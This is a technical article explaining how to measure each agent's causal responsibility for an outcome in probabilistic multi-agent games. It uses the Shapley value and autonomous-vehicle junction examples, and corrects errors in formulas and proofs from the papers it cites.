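# Counterfactual responsibility for AI agents: measuring each agent's causal contribution to an outcome within a bounded number of steps

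## Agents, strategies and bounded histories

Counterfactual responsibility measures how much an agent contributed to an outcome. It compares what happened, or was likely to happen, with what would have been likely had the agent behaved differently. Lawyers and philosophers have long reasoned this way about people. Computer scientists have applied the idea to systems in which several robots, vehicles or programs act at once, so that an outcome seldom depends on only one of them. One way to build such a measure is to model the agents' interaction as a game, compute how probable the outcome was under the strategies they followed, and divide among them the part of that probability that other strategies would have removed.

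*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) illustrates the problem with two autonomous vehicles approaching an uncontrolled junction in snow. Each has the goal of getting through quickly and can either brake or not. When braking, vehicle 1 slides and fails to stop with probability 0.2, and vehicle 2 with probability 0.6. They crash unless at least one of them stops, so a crash is certain if neither brakes. The probability of a crash is 0.2 if only vehicle 1 brakes, 0.6 if only vehicle 2 brakes, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both brake, because both would have to slide.

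Suppose that neither vehicle brakes and they crash. Braking by vehicle 1 alone would have cut the probability of the crash by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2, while braking by vehicle 2 alone would have cut it by 0.4, to 0.6. It seems natural to hold vehicle 1 more responsible because it was better able to prevent the crash, and Mu and Najib share the intuition that capability matters. But the two reductions add up to 1.2, which is more than the 0.88 by which the vehicles could have cut the probability together. They overlap because once one vehicle has braked, the other has less risk left to remove. A fair division therefore needs a further rule. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contributions to different groups. Applying the rule requires an exact description of who acts, what they can do and what counts as the outcome.

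Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's structural causal models offer one such description. Equations compute each variable from others, and a counterfactual is evaluated by overriding one variable and recomputing the rest. Hana Chockler and Halpern used these models to define a degree of responsibility. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that this degree depends on how many changes to events are needed before the cause makes a difference to the effect. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) used games instead because they found structural equations too weak to represent agency, knowledge and the order of moves naturally. Mu and Najib chose a game because they wanted to study outcomes that unfold over time among agents with strategies.

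### The junction as a game

The model is a concurrent stochastic game, which Mu, Najib and Oren (2025), in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, trace to 1953 work by Lloyd Shapley, after whom the Shapley value is named. Such a game has a finite set of agents, here the two vehicles, and a finite set of states, or situations the system can be in. The junction has three states: approach, crash and safe passage. The game starts at the approach. In each state, every agent has a set of actions, and a joint action consists of one action for every agent. At the approach, each vehicle can brake or not brake, so there are four joint actions.

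The last component of the game is the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and joint action. If both vehicles brake at the approach, the next state is the crash with probability 0.12 and safe passage with probability 0.88. Once the vehicles have crashed or passed, the game stays in that state permanently.

"Concurrent" means that the agents choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choices. In the simpler turn-based games, only one agent has a choice in each state, so vehicle 2 could see vehicle 1 brake before deciding to keep going. In *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) consider simultaneous choice the more realistic picture of interacting agents, and Mu and Najib largely follow their version of the model. "Stochastic" means that the transitions involve chance,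 which in the example comes from the ice.

The model assumes that the probabilities for the ice are known exactly. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval, because in practice people often estimate these numbers from limited data. If we knew only that vehicle 1 fails to stop with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the probability of a crash when both brake would be between 0.06 and 0.18. A degree of responsibility computed from the single figure 0.12 has at least that much uncertainty.

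An agent's strategy gives the probability that it takes each available action. Mu and Najib assume memoryless strategies, in which these probabilities depend only on the current state. A vehicle has a choice only at the approach, so its strategy is determined by the probability that it brakes there, written $x_1$ for the first vehicle and $x_2$ for the second. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each agent, here the pair $(x_1, x_2)$. The profile in which neither vehicle ever brakes is $(0, 0)$.

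This restriction matters because an agent facing a deadline may want to behave differently with one step to go than with ten. Mu and Najib acknowledge that bounded outcomes may call for memory, which they leave to future work. Kwiatkowska and colleagues let a strategy depend on everything that has happened so far, but an agent doesn't need to remember that much. He and Parker prove that in games between two opposed players with a fixed number of steps, each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state and the current step.

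### The probability of a history

A history is a finite sequence of states and joint actions, such as "approach, both brake, crash". Its length is the number of steps, that is, of joint actions in it. Once the profile is fixed, the only things left to chance are the agents' own randomising and the transitions, so every history has a definite probability. For a history $\rho$ that runs through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_k$ by way of the joint actions $a^0, \dots, a^{k-1}$, with $n$ agents, it is

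$$P(\rho)=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\left[\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i(s_j)(a_i^j)\right)\cdot\Delta(s_j,a^j,s_{j+1})\right]$$

Here $\sigma_i(s_j)(a_i^j)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i^j$ in state $s_j$, and $\Delta(s_j,a^j,s_{j+1})$ is the probability that the joint action $a^j$ then leads to state $s_{j+1}$. For each step, the formula multiplies all the agents' action probabilities by the transition probability. It then multiplies the results for all the steps together.

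In their preprint, Mu and Najib omit the factor $\Delta$ from this product and start it at $j=1$, which also leaves out the first joint action. The formula in Mu and colleagues has the same two gaps. If both vehicles brake for certain, two one-step histories are possible, one ending in a crash and the other in safe passage. The printed product has no factors for a one-step history, so it equals 1 for each, and the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up to 2. Starting at $j=0$ does not fix this, because braking has probability 1 in both histories. With the transition factor included, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. This looks like a slip in writing the formula down, because Mu and Najib's own examples use the value 0.12, which can only be obtained by including the transitions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the full product.

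Now suppose each vehicle brakes independently with probability one half. Each of the four joint actions then has probability 0.25, and the one-step histories are as follows.

| Joint action | Probability of a crash after it | History ending in a crash | History ending in safe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only vehicle 1 brakes | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Only vehicle 2 brakes | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
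| Both brake | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The inner product in the formula assumes that the agents randomise independently. If two vehicles instead share one coin toss, with vehicle 1 braking on heads and vehicle 2 on tails, they crash with probability 0.4, although each still brakes half the time. No pair $(x_1, x_2)$ describes that arrangement. Representing it requires adding the coin to the game as a state that both vehicles can see before they choose.

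The junction example ends after one step. To get a longer history, suppose the road is a loop, so vehicles that get through safely return to the same approach. The history "approach, both brake, approach, neither brakes, crash" then has probability (0.25 × 0.88) × (0.25 × 1) = 0.055. Memoryless vehicles must brake with the same probability on both laps because the state is the same. A step-dependent strategy can also depend on how many steps remain, so a vehicle could brake on the first lap and risk not braking on the last.

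### Outcomes as sets of histories

An outcome such as "a crash within $k$ steps" is a set of histories, namely all those of $k$ steps in which the crash state appears somewhere. The number $k$ is the horizon. The probability of the outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the histories in the set. At the original junction with a horizon of one step, four histories can end in a crash, one for each joint action, and for any profile their sum simplifies to

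$$P(\text{crash})=(1-0.8\,x_1)(1-0.4\,x_2)$$

The first factor is the probability that vehicle 1 does not stop, either because it never braked or because it slid. The second factor is the same probability for vehicle 2. Their product is 1 at (0, 0), 0.12 at (1, 1), and 0.48, the value in the table, at (0.5, 0.5).

At this junction, a horizon of a hundred steps would give the same results as a horizon of one, because the outcome is decided in the first step. On the loop road, the horizon matters because vehicles that don't crash meet at the junction again. If each vehicle brakes half the time, the probability of a crash within two steps is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.73.

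The sum should run over histories of exactly $k$ steps, or over histories that stop at the first crash. Mu and Najib write it over histories "up to and including" the $k$th state, and a reader could take this to include both shorter histories and their continuations. At the original junction, with neither vehicle braking and a horizon of two, the history that reaches the crash has probability 1, and so does the same history with one more step spent in the crash state, so adding both gives 2.

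Outcomes can describe more than reaching one bad state. Mu and Najib express them in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a sequence of states unfolds. Its two basic forms are "in the next state" and "this holds until that does, within $k$ steps". Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the second form for a robot that has to reach its goal within ten steps without crashing on the way. A history in which the robot crashes and then reaches the goal does not count as this outcome. The method requires only that a history of $k$ steps be enough to tell whether the outcome occurred.

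### Kinds of responsibility

Such a model measures causal responsibility, which is how much an agent's choice of strategy contributed to the outcome. Blameworthiness is different because it may depend on what the agent knew, what it intended and what would have been lost by acting differently. If vehicle 2 had been carrying a patient to hospital, its effect on the probability of a crash would have been the same, but most people would judge it differently. Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility, though they hope their approach can contribute to doing so. Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness" because their account leaves out values, intent and morality.

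*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of causal responsibility. An agent is actively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome by acting differently but the others could not have prevented it. It is passively responsible if the outcome would not have occurred had it acted differently while everyone else did the same as before. It is contributively responsible if it belonged to a group whose combined actions brought about the outcome and would not have been enough without its own. If neither vehicle brakes on a dry road, where braking always works, neither is actively responsible for the crash, because the other could have prevented it by braking. Both are passively responsible, and both are also contributively responsible because the crash required both failures to brake. On ice, a yes-or-no answer is not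 enough, because braking by vehicle 1 would probably, but not certainly, have prevented the crash. A degree of responsibility has to reflect that probability.

Responsibility can also be assessed either before anything has happened, by asking who can prevent an outcome, or afterwards, by asking who could have prevented it. For the first case, Baier and colleagues define forward responsibility, which belongs to a smallest group of agents who can guarantee that the outcome does not occur, whatever the others do. At the icy junction no group qualifies, since a crash remains possible even if both vehicles brake. Every agent's share is therefore zero, although the vehicles can reduce the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.12. A measure based on differences in probability can capture this reduction, which is a good reason to use one.

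Baier and colleagues define two kinds of backward-looking responsibility, both for a particular course of events that ended in the outcome. Causal responsibility holds the other agents' strategies fixed and ignores what anyone knew. Strategic responsibility requires that the agents could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome, given what they knew at the time. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, knowing that exactly one of their rifles holds a live bullet but not which one, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet bears all the causal responsibility. All ten share the strategic responsibility equally, because they could have been sure of sparing the prisoner only if they had all held their fire. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lesperance, 2026) proves, in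 a related game model, that causal and strategic responsibility do not always coincide.

Mu and Najib also call their measure backward-looking, but its inputs are different. It takes a strategy profile and an outcome, and does not depend on whether the outcome occurred. If each vehicle brakes half the time, the degrees of responsibility are the same whether or not there is a crash, and anyone who knows the strategies can compute the degrees before the vehicles set off. An investigator who knows only that there was a crash, and perhaps that vehicle 2 braked, would have to infer the strategies before applying the measure.

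## What the other agents are assumed to do

Suppose again that neither vehicle brakes at the icy junction and they crash. Braking by vehicle 1 would have reduced the probability of a crash by 0.8 if vehicle 2 still did not brake, but by only 0.48 (from 0.6 to 0.12) if vehicle 2 had braked too. So we have to specify what vehicle 2 does before we can say what would have happened if vehicle 1 had braked.

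The simplest assumption is that the other agents keep to their strategies. Vehicle 2 then does not brake, so if vehicle 1 had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2. We could instead let the others do anything and ask what vehicle 1's choice guarantees. If it brakes, the probability of a crash lies between 0.12 and 0.2, and if it doesn't, between 0.6 and 1. Mu and Najib assume that the agents who are free to change their strategies do their best to prevent the outcome. This is close to letting them do anything, because an outcome is certain under everything they could do if and only if it is certain when they try to prevent it. But when chance plays a part, letting them do anything gives a range of probabilities, while Mu and Najib's assumption gives the lowest probability in that range.

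An agent that keeps the same strategy may act differently when another agent does. Suppose that on a dry road vehicle 1 can flash its lights before the junction, and vehicle 2's strategy is to stop if it sees them flash. Vehicle 1 does not flash, neither vehicle stops, and they crash. Flashing would have prevented the crash if we hold vehicle 2's strategy fixed, but not if we hold its actions fixed. Mu and Najib hold strategies fixed, which makes sense for a program whose rule we know.

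### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

Mu and Oren take the distinction between active, passive and contributive responsibility from *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023), which defines the three kinds for situations without chance. In that paper, each agent follows a plan, a fixed sequence of actions, and the plans together determine what happens.

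Active and passive responsibility differ in whose plans stay fixed. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its plan leads to that outcome whatever the other agents do, and some combination of plans for all the agents would avoid it. Without the second condition, agents could be responsible for unavoidable events such as the sunrise. An agent is passively responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by changing its own plan while everyone else kept theirs.

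Parker and colleagues also use a junction as an example. At each of two steps, each vehicle either moves or waits, and the vehicles collide if they move at the same time. If they collide, vehicle 1 is passively responsible because it could have waited a step, but it is not actively responsible because vehicle 2 could have waited too. If both vehicles wait at both steps, vehicle 1 is actively responsible for not getting across, because vehicle 2 could not have changed that by acting differently. Vehicle 1 is also passively responsible, because it could have moved.

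Both definitions can fail when an outcome has more causes than it needs. In another example from Parker and colleagues, three men push a car off a cliff, which takes at least two of them. None of the men is actively responsible, because the other two could have stopped pushing. None is passively responsible either, because the other two would have pushed the car off without him. Yet it seems wrong to say that none of them was responsible.

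Contributive responsibility, adapted from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, covers such cases. An agent is contributively responsible if some coalition that includes it guarantees the outcome whatever the remaining agents do, and the plans of the coalition's other members are not enough to guarantee it. Any two of the men form such a coalition, so all three are contributively responsible. Active responsibility is the special case in which the coalition contains only the agent, and passive responsibility is the case in which it contains every agent.

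An agent can be actively responsible without being passively responsible. Suppose two lorries park across the only lane into a depot, and either would block it alone. Each driver's choice guarantees the blockage, but moving one lorry would leave the other in the way. Mu and Oren's short definition of active responsibility also requires that the agent could have prevented the outcome alone, so neither driver would count as actively responsible. Parker and colleagues require only that all the agents together could have prevented it, which handles this case better.

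They also prove that whenever an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. With every agent's plan fixed as it was when the outcome occurred, the outcome is guaranteed. If we then free the agents one at a time to do anything, the guarantee must disappear by the time all of them are free, because the outcome was avoidable. The agent whose freeing removes the guarantee is contributively responsible.

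### Outcomes that nobody can surely prevent

Mu and Oren (2024), in *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the three definitions to games with chance, where the same actions can lead to several histories. The definitions must then specify how many of those histories have to avoid the outcome. For active and passive responsibility, their wording requires an alternative that avoids the outcome in some histories, but their formulas require one that avoids it in all of them. For contributive responsibility, both the wording and the formula require avoiding it in all histories.

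The wording and the formulas give different results at the icy junction. If neither vehicle brakes, braking by either one would have avoided the crash in some histories but not all. Both vehicles are then passively responsible under the wording, but neither is responsible in any of the three senses under the formulas because, as with forward responsibility, a crash remains possible even if both brake. The result Parker and colleagues proved therefore does not extend to a crash that the vehicles could only have made less likely.

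*Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in definitions that require the agents to have been able to prevent the outcome. In its example, a health adviser chooses a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. Treatment A lowers this to 55%, B to 30% and C to 10%. No treatment is certain to prevent death, so under these definitions the adviser is never responsible, even if it prescribes A and the patient dies.

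Gladyshev and colleagues consider several ways to close the gap. An agent could be responsible for taking the risk above a fixed threshold when it could have stayed below, but they point out that laws against endangering people don't usually specify a number. It could also be responsible for not making the risk as low as possible, in which case an adviser who prescribes A or B is responsible. This standard is demanding, because a self-driving car with a 0.001% risk of an accident would be responsible merely for driving on when it could stop in a car park and reduce the risk to zero. They therefore also define responsibility for increasing the existing risk, which applies to the car only if it speeds up. By this definition, the adviser can prescribe A without being responsible, because the resulting 55% risk is lower than the existing 60%. They conclude that different settings may need different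 definitions.

### The coalition value

Mu and Najib measure responsibility by differences in probability, so they don't need anyone to have been able to rule the outcome out. Mu and colleagues had already attached degrees to active and passive responsibility in this kind of game, but as ratios. The new measure starts from the coalition value $v(A)$, which is the lowest probability of the outcome that the agents outside coalition $A$ can achieve while $A$ keeps to its strategies in the profile:

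$$v(A)=\min_{\tau_{-A}}P(\text{outcome}\mid\sigma_A,\tau_{-A})$$

Here $\sigma_A$ stands for the strategies of $A$'s members in the profile, and $\tau_{-A}$ ranges over all the strategies the other agents could follow.

Suppose neither vehicle brakes in the original profile. If the coalition contains both vehicles, neither is free to change, and the crash probability $v$ is 1. If it contains only vehicle 1, vehicle 1 still does not brake, but vehicle 2 does its best to prevent the crash by braking, and the probability falls to 0.6. If it contains only vehicle 2, vehicle 1 brakes and the probability is 0.2. If the coalition is empty, both vehicles brake and the probability is 0.12. The value for vehicle 1 is higher than the value for vehicle 2 because it is the risk that remains when vehicle 2 brakes, and vehicle 2's brakes are worse.

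The same steps work for any profile. A vehicle in the coalition contributes its probability of failing to stop under its strategy, which is $1-0.8x_1$ for vehicle 1 and $1-0.4x_2$ for vehicle 2. A vehicle outside the coalition contributes its lowest possible probability of failing to stop, which is 0.2 for vehicle 1 and 0.6 for vehicle 2.

| Coalition | Neither brakes | Only vehicle 1 brakes | Each brakes half the time |
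|---|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles | 1 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Vehicle 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Vehicle 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Neither vehicle | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The top row is the probability of a crash under the profile, and the bottom row is the lowest probability the vehicles could achieve together. The difference is the attributable value, which is 0.88 if neither brakes, 0.08 if only vehicle 1 does, and 0.36 if each brakes half the time. The measure therefore compares the agents' behavior with the safest behavior available to them, rather than with an existing level of risk. If the health adviser were the only agent, the attributable value would be 0.45 for treatment A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C.

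The coalition value also covers the assumption that the others keep to their strategies. If every agent except vehicle 1 belongs to the coalition, then $v$ is the lowest probability that vehicle 1 could have achieved by changing its strategy alone. In the setting of Parker and colleagues, where agents follow plans and nothing is left to chance, $v$ can only be 0 or 1. All three of their definitions then require a coalition containing the agent whose value is 1 with the agent and 0 without it:

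| Kind of responsibility of agent $i$ | Value with the agent | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | $v(\{i\})=1$ | $v(\varnothing)=0$ |
| Passive | $v(\text{all agents})=1$ | $v(\text{all except } i)=0$ |
| Contributive | $v(A)=1$ for some $A$ containing $i$ | $v(A\setminus\{i\})=0$ |

Adding an agent to a coalition never lowers $v$. To prove this, take a coalition $A$ and an agent $i$ outside it. When only $A$ keeps to its strategies, agent $i$ is free, and one of the things it can do is follow its strategy in the profile. The agents outside $A$ can therefore produce every probability that the agents outside $A\cup\{i\}$ can produce, and perhaps lower ones. The minimum over a larger set of options can't be higher, so

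$$v(A)\le v(A\cup\{i\})$$

Therefore, no agent can make a negative contribution. If only vehicle 1 brakes, the value stays at 0.12 when vehicle 1 joins the empty coalition and at 0.2 when it joins vehicle 2, so its contribution is zero in both cases.

The proof depends on the free agents trying to prevent the outcome. If every free vehicle instead braked half the time, the probability of a crash with both vehicles free would be 0.48. If vehicle 1 kept to its strategy of always braking, the probability would fall to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and vehicle 1 would have a negative contribution. We could treat this as credit for careful driving, but the credit would depend on what we took to be normal driving. If we assume that free agents prevent the outcome as well as they can, we don't have to define what is normal.

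### A yes-or-no definition that disagrees with the numbers

Mu and Najib also give a yes-or-no definition of responsibility, based on the NESS test, which an act passes if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. An agent is responsible if it belongs to some coalition whose strategies guarantee the outcome, whatever the others do, but would not guarantee it without the agent's strategy. If neither vehicle brakes, their two strategies together guarantee a crash but neither does so alone, so both vehicles are responsible.

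Now suppose only vehicle 1 brakes. The probability of a crash is 0.2. No coalition guarantees a crash, since even both vehicles together have a value of only 0.2, so nobody is responsible under the yes-or-no definition. But vehicle 2 raised the risk from 0.12 to 0.2 by not braking, and the coalition values reflect this difference of 0.08.

The mismatch also occurs when the risk is large. If vehicle 1 brakes with probability 0.01 and vehicle 2 never brakes, the probability of a crash is 0.992, of which 0.872 is attributable to the vehicles, yet neither is responsible by the yes-or-no definition. If vehicle 1 never brakes either, the attributable probability rises only to 0.88, but both vehicles become responsible.

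An agent that is responsible by the yes-or-no definition always has a positive degree of responsibility. Such an agent raises the value of at least one coalition to 1 from a lower value, and it cannot lower the value of any other. The Shapley value averages the agent's contributions and gives every coalition some weight, so the average is positive. Under a yes-or-no definition that matched the degrees, an agent would be responsible whenever it raised the value of at least one coalition, even if that value stayed below 1. Vehicle 2 would then be responsible when only vehicle 1 brakes.

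### Crediting the others with prevention

It seems fair to assume that the free vehicles would try to prevent a crash at the junction. Braking is the safest choice for each vehicle whatever the other does, so they don't need to know each other's plans or agree on anything.

In other cases, agents can reliably avoid the outcome only by coordinating. Suppose two vehicles meet head-on on a narrow road. Each can pull over to its own left or its own right, and they collide unless both choose left or both choose right. With no rule of the road and no time to signal, each picks a side at random, and they collide with probability 0.5. Neither vehicle could have lowered this probability alone, because both sides are equally good against a vehicle that chooses at random. But the value of the empty coalition is 0, since two free vehicles could choose the same side. The measure therefore attributes the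 whole 0.5 to the vehicles because they had no agreement, even though they had no way to make one.

The assumption can also shift responsibility from one agent to another. The example could also include an attendant who opens a gate and lets both vehicles onto the narrow road, where they would not have met if the gate had stayed shut. If only the attendant keeps to its strategy, the measure assumes that the two vehicles coordinate, so the attendant's coalition value is 0. If they can't coordinate, a more realistic value would be 0.5, and the attendant's choice alone would account for the whole risk.

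The free agents also need to know what the coalition will do. If vehicle 1 always pulls over to its left, its coalition value is 0 only because vehicle 2 is assumed to choose left as well. Gladyshev and colleagues are stricter, and hold a group responsible only if its members knew which strategy would have worked. They point out that someone may know that some password opens a safe without knowing which one. A version of $v(A)$ with this requirement would take the minimum only over strategies the free agents could have known to choose, so it would generally be higher than Mu and Najib's value.

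Agents can sometimes coordinate without communicating. Parker and colleagues prove that an avoidable harm does not occur if every agent follows a plan that could never make that agent passively responsible for the harm, whatever the others do. Braking on a dry road is such a plan. No such plan exists on the narrow road, because whichever side a vehicle chooses, the other might choose the opposite side, and switching would then have avoided the collision. Assuming that agents will prevent the harm is therefore a much stronger assumption on the narrow road than on the dry one.

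One could also assume the worst of the other agents. Gladyshev and colleagues ask whether a group could have prevented the harm, or kept its probability below a threshold, whatever the others did. They contrast this with the passive responsibility of Mu and colleagues, which holds the others' behaviour fixed. At the icy junction, suppose the threshold is 0.15 and only vehicle 1 brakes, so the risk is 0.2. Neither vehicle could have guaranteed a risk below the threshold alone, because the other might not have braked. The smallest group that could have guaranteed it contains both vehicles, so vehicle 1 belongs to the responsible group even though it braked. With vehicle 1's strategy held fixed, vehicle 2 alone could have reduced the risk to 0.12. The coalition values likewise assign vehicle 1 no contribution, which seems the better answer here.

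Assuming that free agents try to prevent the outcome makes less sense when the outcome is desirable. Suppose both vehicles brake and we ask how much each contributed to their safe passage, which has probability 0.88. The coalition value is 0.8 for vehicle 1, 0.4 for vehicle 2 and 0 for the empty coalition. We get these values only by assuming that a free vehicle refuses to brake in order to cause a crash.

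Mu and Najib suggest taking the maximum instead of the minimum for desirable outcomes, but they only conjecture the properties of the resulting measure. If that is the only change, we can derive some of them. Safe passage occurs exactly when a crash does not, so its highest probability is 1 minus the lowest probability of a crash. If neither vehicle brakes, the new values for safe passage are therefore 1 minus those for a crash: 0 for the coalition of both vehicles, 0.4 for vehicle 1 alone, 0.8 for vehicle 2 alone and 0.88 for the empty coalition. It follows that adding an agent to a coalition can never raise the new value, and that every contribution to safe passage is the corresponding contribution to a crash with its sign reversed.

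The new version therefore measures how far the agents fell short of the best they could have done. If both vehicles brake, every coalition has the value 0.88 and there is nothing to divide, so careful drivers get no credit for arriving safely. To give them credit, we would have to keep the minimum, and so keep assuming that the others would have tried to crash.

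## Dividing responsibility with the Shapley value

If neither vehicle brakes at the icy junction, the amounts by which each alone could have reduced the risk add up to 1.2, but the two vehicles together could have reduced it by only 0.88. Comparing one agent at a time therefore counts part of the avoidable risk twice.

A one-agent comparison can also miss avoidable harm entirely. The two lorry drivers blocking the lane into the depot could have kept it clear together, but neither could have cleared it alone, so the comparison assigns no responsibility to either.

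Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found both errors in a simulation with four agents. At each step, every agent moves to the upper or lower level of a graph. The agents have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the team gains a point if the weights on the lower level add up to at least a set threshold and loses a point otherwise. All four agents always choose the upper level. With a threshold of 1, any agent could have won every point alone, so each gets the blame for the whole shortfall, and the total blame is four times too large. With a threshold of 7, no agent could have reached the threshold alone, so none gets any blame.

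We therefore have to look at what each agent contributes to groups of different sizes. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does this to some extent. But as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* points out, it ignores how many different sets of changes would alter the effect, and researchers have turned to the Shapley value to account for all of these sets.

### Averaging over the orders of joining

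The Shapley value was originally a way to divide a financial surplus among the producers who created it together. To use it for responsibility, we start with every agent free to prevent the outcome, then return them one at a time to their strategies in the profile. Each time an agent returns, the risk rises or stays the same, and we assign any increase to that agent. The increase may depend on who returned earlier, so we average each agent's increase over every possible order.

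With two vehicles there are two orders. If neither vehicle brakes in the profile, each contribution is the difference between two of the coalition values we already have.

| Order | Vehicle 1's contribution | Vehicle 2's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 first | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Vehicle 2 first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

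The degrees of responsibility are therefore 0.64 for vehicle 1 and 0.24 for vehicle 2, as Mu and Najib also calculate. For any number of agents $n$, with $N$ as the set of all of them, the degree of agent $i$ is

$$D_i=\sum_{J\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{i\})-v(J)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every coalition $J$ that agent $i$ could join. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the agents in which the members of $J$, and nobody else, come before $i$. There are $|J|!$ ways to arrange the agents before $i$ and $(n-|J|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, so the fraction is the product of these two numbers divided by $n!$, the total number of orderings.

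With three agents, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other agent and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. In the example of the three men who push a car off a cliff, at least two are needed to move it. A man therefore makes a difference only if exactly one of the others has joined before him. There are two such coalitions, each with a weight of 1/6, so his degree of responsibility is 1/3.

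At the junction, we can work out the degrees for any profile. If the vehicles brake with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, the formula gives

$$D_1=(1-x_1)(0.64-0.16\,x_2),\qquad D_2=(1-x_2)(0.24-0.16\,x_1)$$

If each vehicle brakes half the time, the degrees are 0.28 and 0.08. If only vehicle 1 brakes, they are 0 and 0.08. Vehicle 2's degree is higher, at 0.24, when neither vehicle brakes. Vehicle 2 doesn't brake in either of the last two cases, but its failure to brake adds less risk when vehicle 1 will probably stop.

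### What makes the division fair

Mu and Najib prove that these degrees have three properties, which they regard as matters of fairness. The first is efficiency, which means that the degrees add up to the attributable value, so the agents together are responsible for exactly the risk they could have avoided. At the junction, the ice leaves a risk of 0.12 even when both vehicles do their best, and neither vehicle is responsible for that risk.

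Efficiency holds because the intermediate values cancel when the contributions within an order are added. If vehicle 1 goes first, the total is (0.6 − 0.12) + (1 − 0.6) = 1 − 0.12. The same cancellation happens in every order with any number of agents, so the agents' average contributions also add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.

The proof in Mu and Najib's preprint is flawed, although its conclusion is correct. It wrongly applies the cancellation to one fixed coalition, adding the contributions of all the agents outside it and treating the sum as the full attributable value. For the empty coalition at the junction, this sum is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, but the attributable value is 0.88. The proof also assumes that the weights add up to 1 over all the coalitions, but with two agents they add up to 1.5.

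Symmetry requires that two agents have equal degrees if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them. On the dry road, where braking always works, two vehicles that fail to brake have a degree of 1/2 each, as do the drivers of the two lorries. Either vehicle could have prevented the crash alone, but the drivers could have cleared the lane only together. Efficiency and symmetry lead to the same division in both cases, so we can't tell from a degree of 1/2 whether an agent could have prevented the outcome by itself.

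The null-player property gives a degree of zero to an agent that makes no difference to any coalition. A parked car near the junction is a null player, and so is vehicle 1 if it always brakes. The converse also holds here, so an agent with a degree of zero made no difference to any coalition. This isn't true of the Shapley value in general, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out, but here no contribution is negative.

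Other rules also have these three properties, so choosing the Shapley value needs a further reason. Baier and colleagues say they chose it from several measures because it is familiar and standard. Triantafyllou and colleagues give a stronger reason by proving a version of Peyton Young's 1985 theorem for agents that make decisions over time. This version replaces the null-player property with contribution monotonicity, which requires that an agent's degree of responsibility depend only on its own contributions and never fall when they rise. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies contribution monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

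An example with two agents shows why. If each vehicle brakes half the time, vehicle 1 contributes 0.24 when it goes first and 0.32 when it goes second. If both agents in another situation made these same contributions, the attributable value there would be 0.56, and symmetry and efficiency would require that each agent get 0.28. If an agent's degree depends only on its contributions, vehicle 1 must also get 0.28, which is its Shapley value.

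### How ability changes the shares

Vehicle 1 has the higher degree at the junction because it has better brakes. Suppose instead that vehicle 2 could always stop, but neither vehicle brakes. The value of the coalition containing only vehicle 1 falls from 0.6 to 0, and the value of the empty coalition also falls to 0, because vehicle 2 would be certain to prevent the crash in either case. Vehicle 1 now contributes 0 when it goes first and 0.8 when it goes second, so its degree is 0.4. Vehicle 2 contributes 0.2 when it goes first and 1 when it goes second, so its degree is 0.6.

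| Probability that vehicle 2 slides when braking | Degree of vehicle 1 | Degree of vehicle 2 | Attributable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Mu and Najib suggest that if braking were certain to stop vehicle 2, and both vehicles followed the same strategy that sometimes fails to brake, then vehicle 2 should be more responsible for a crash than vehicle 1. The measure gives this result for every such strategy. If both vehicles brake with probability $x$, vehicle 2's degree of responsibility exceeds vehicle 1's by $0.2(1-x)$, which is positive unless they always brake.

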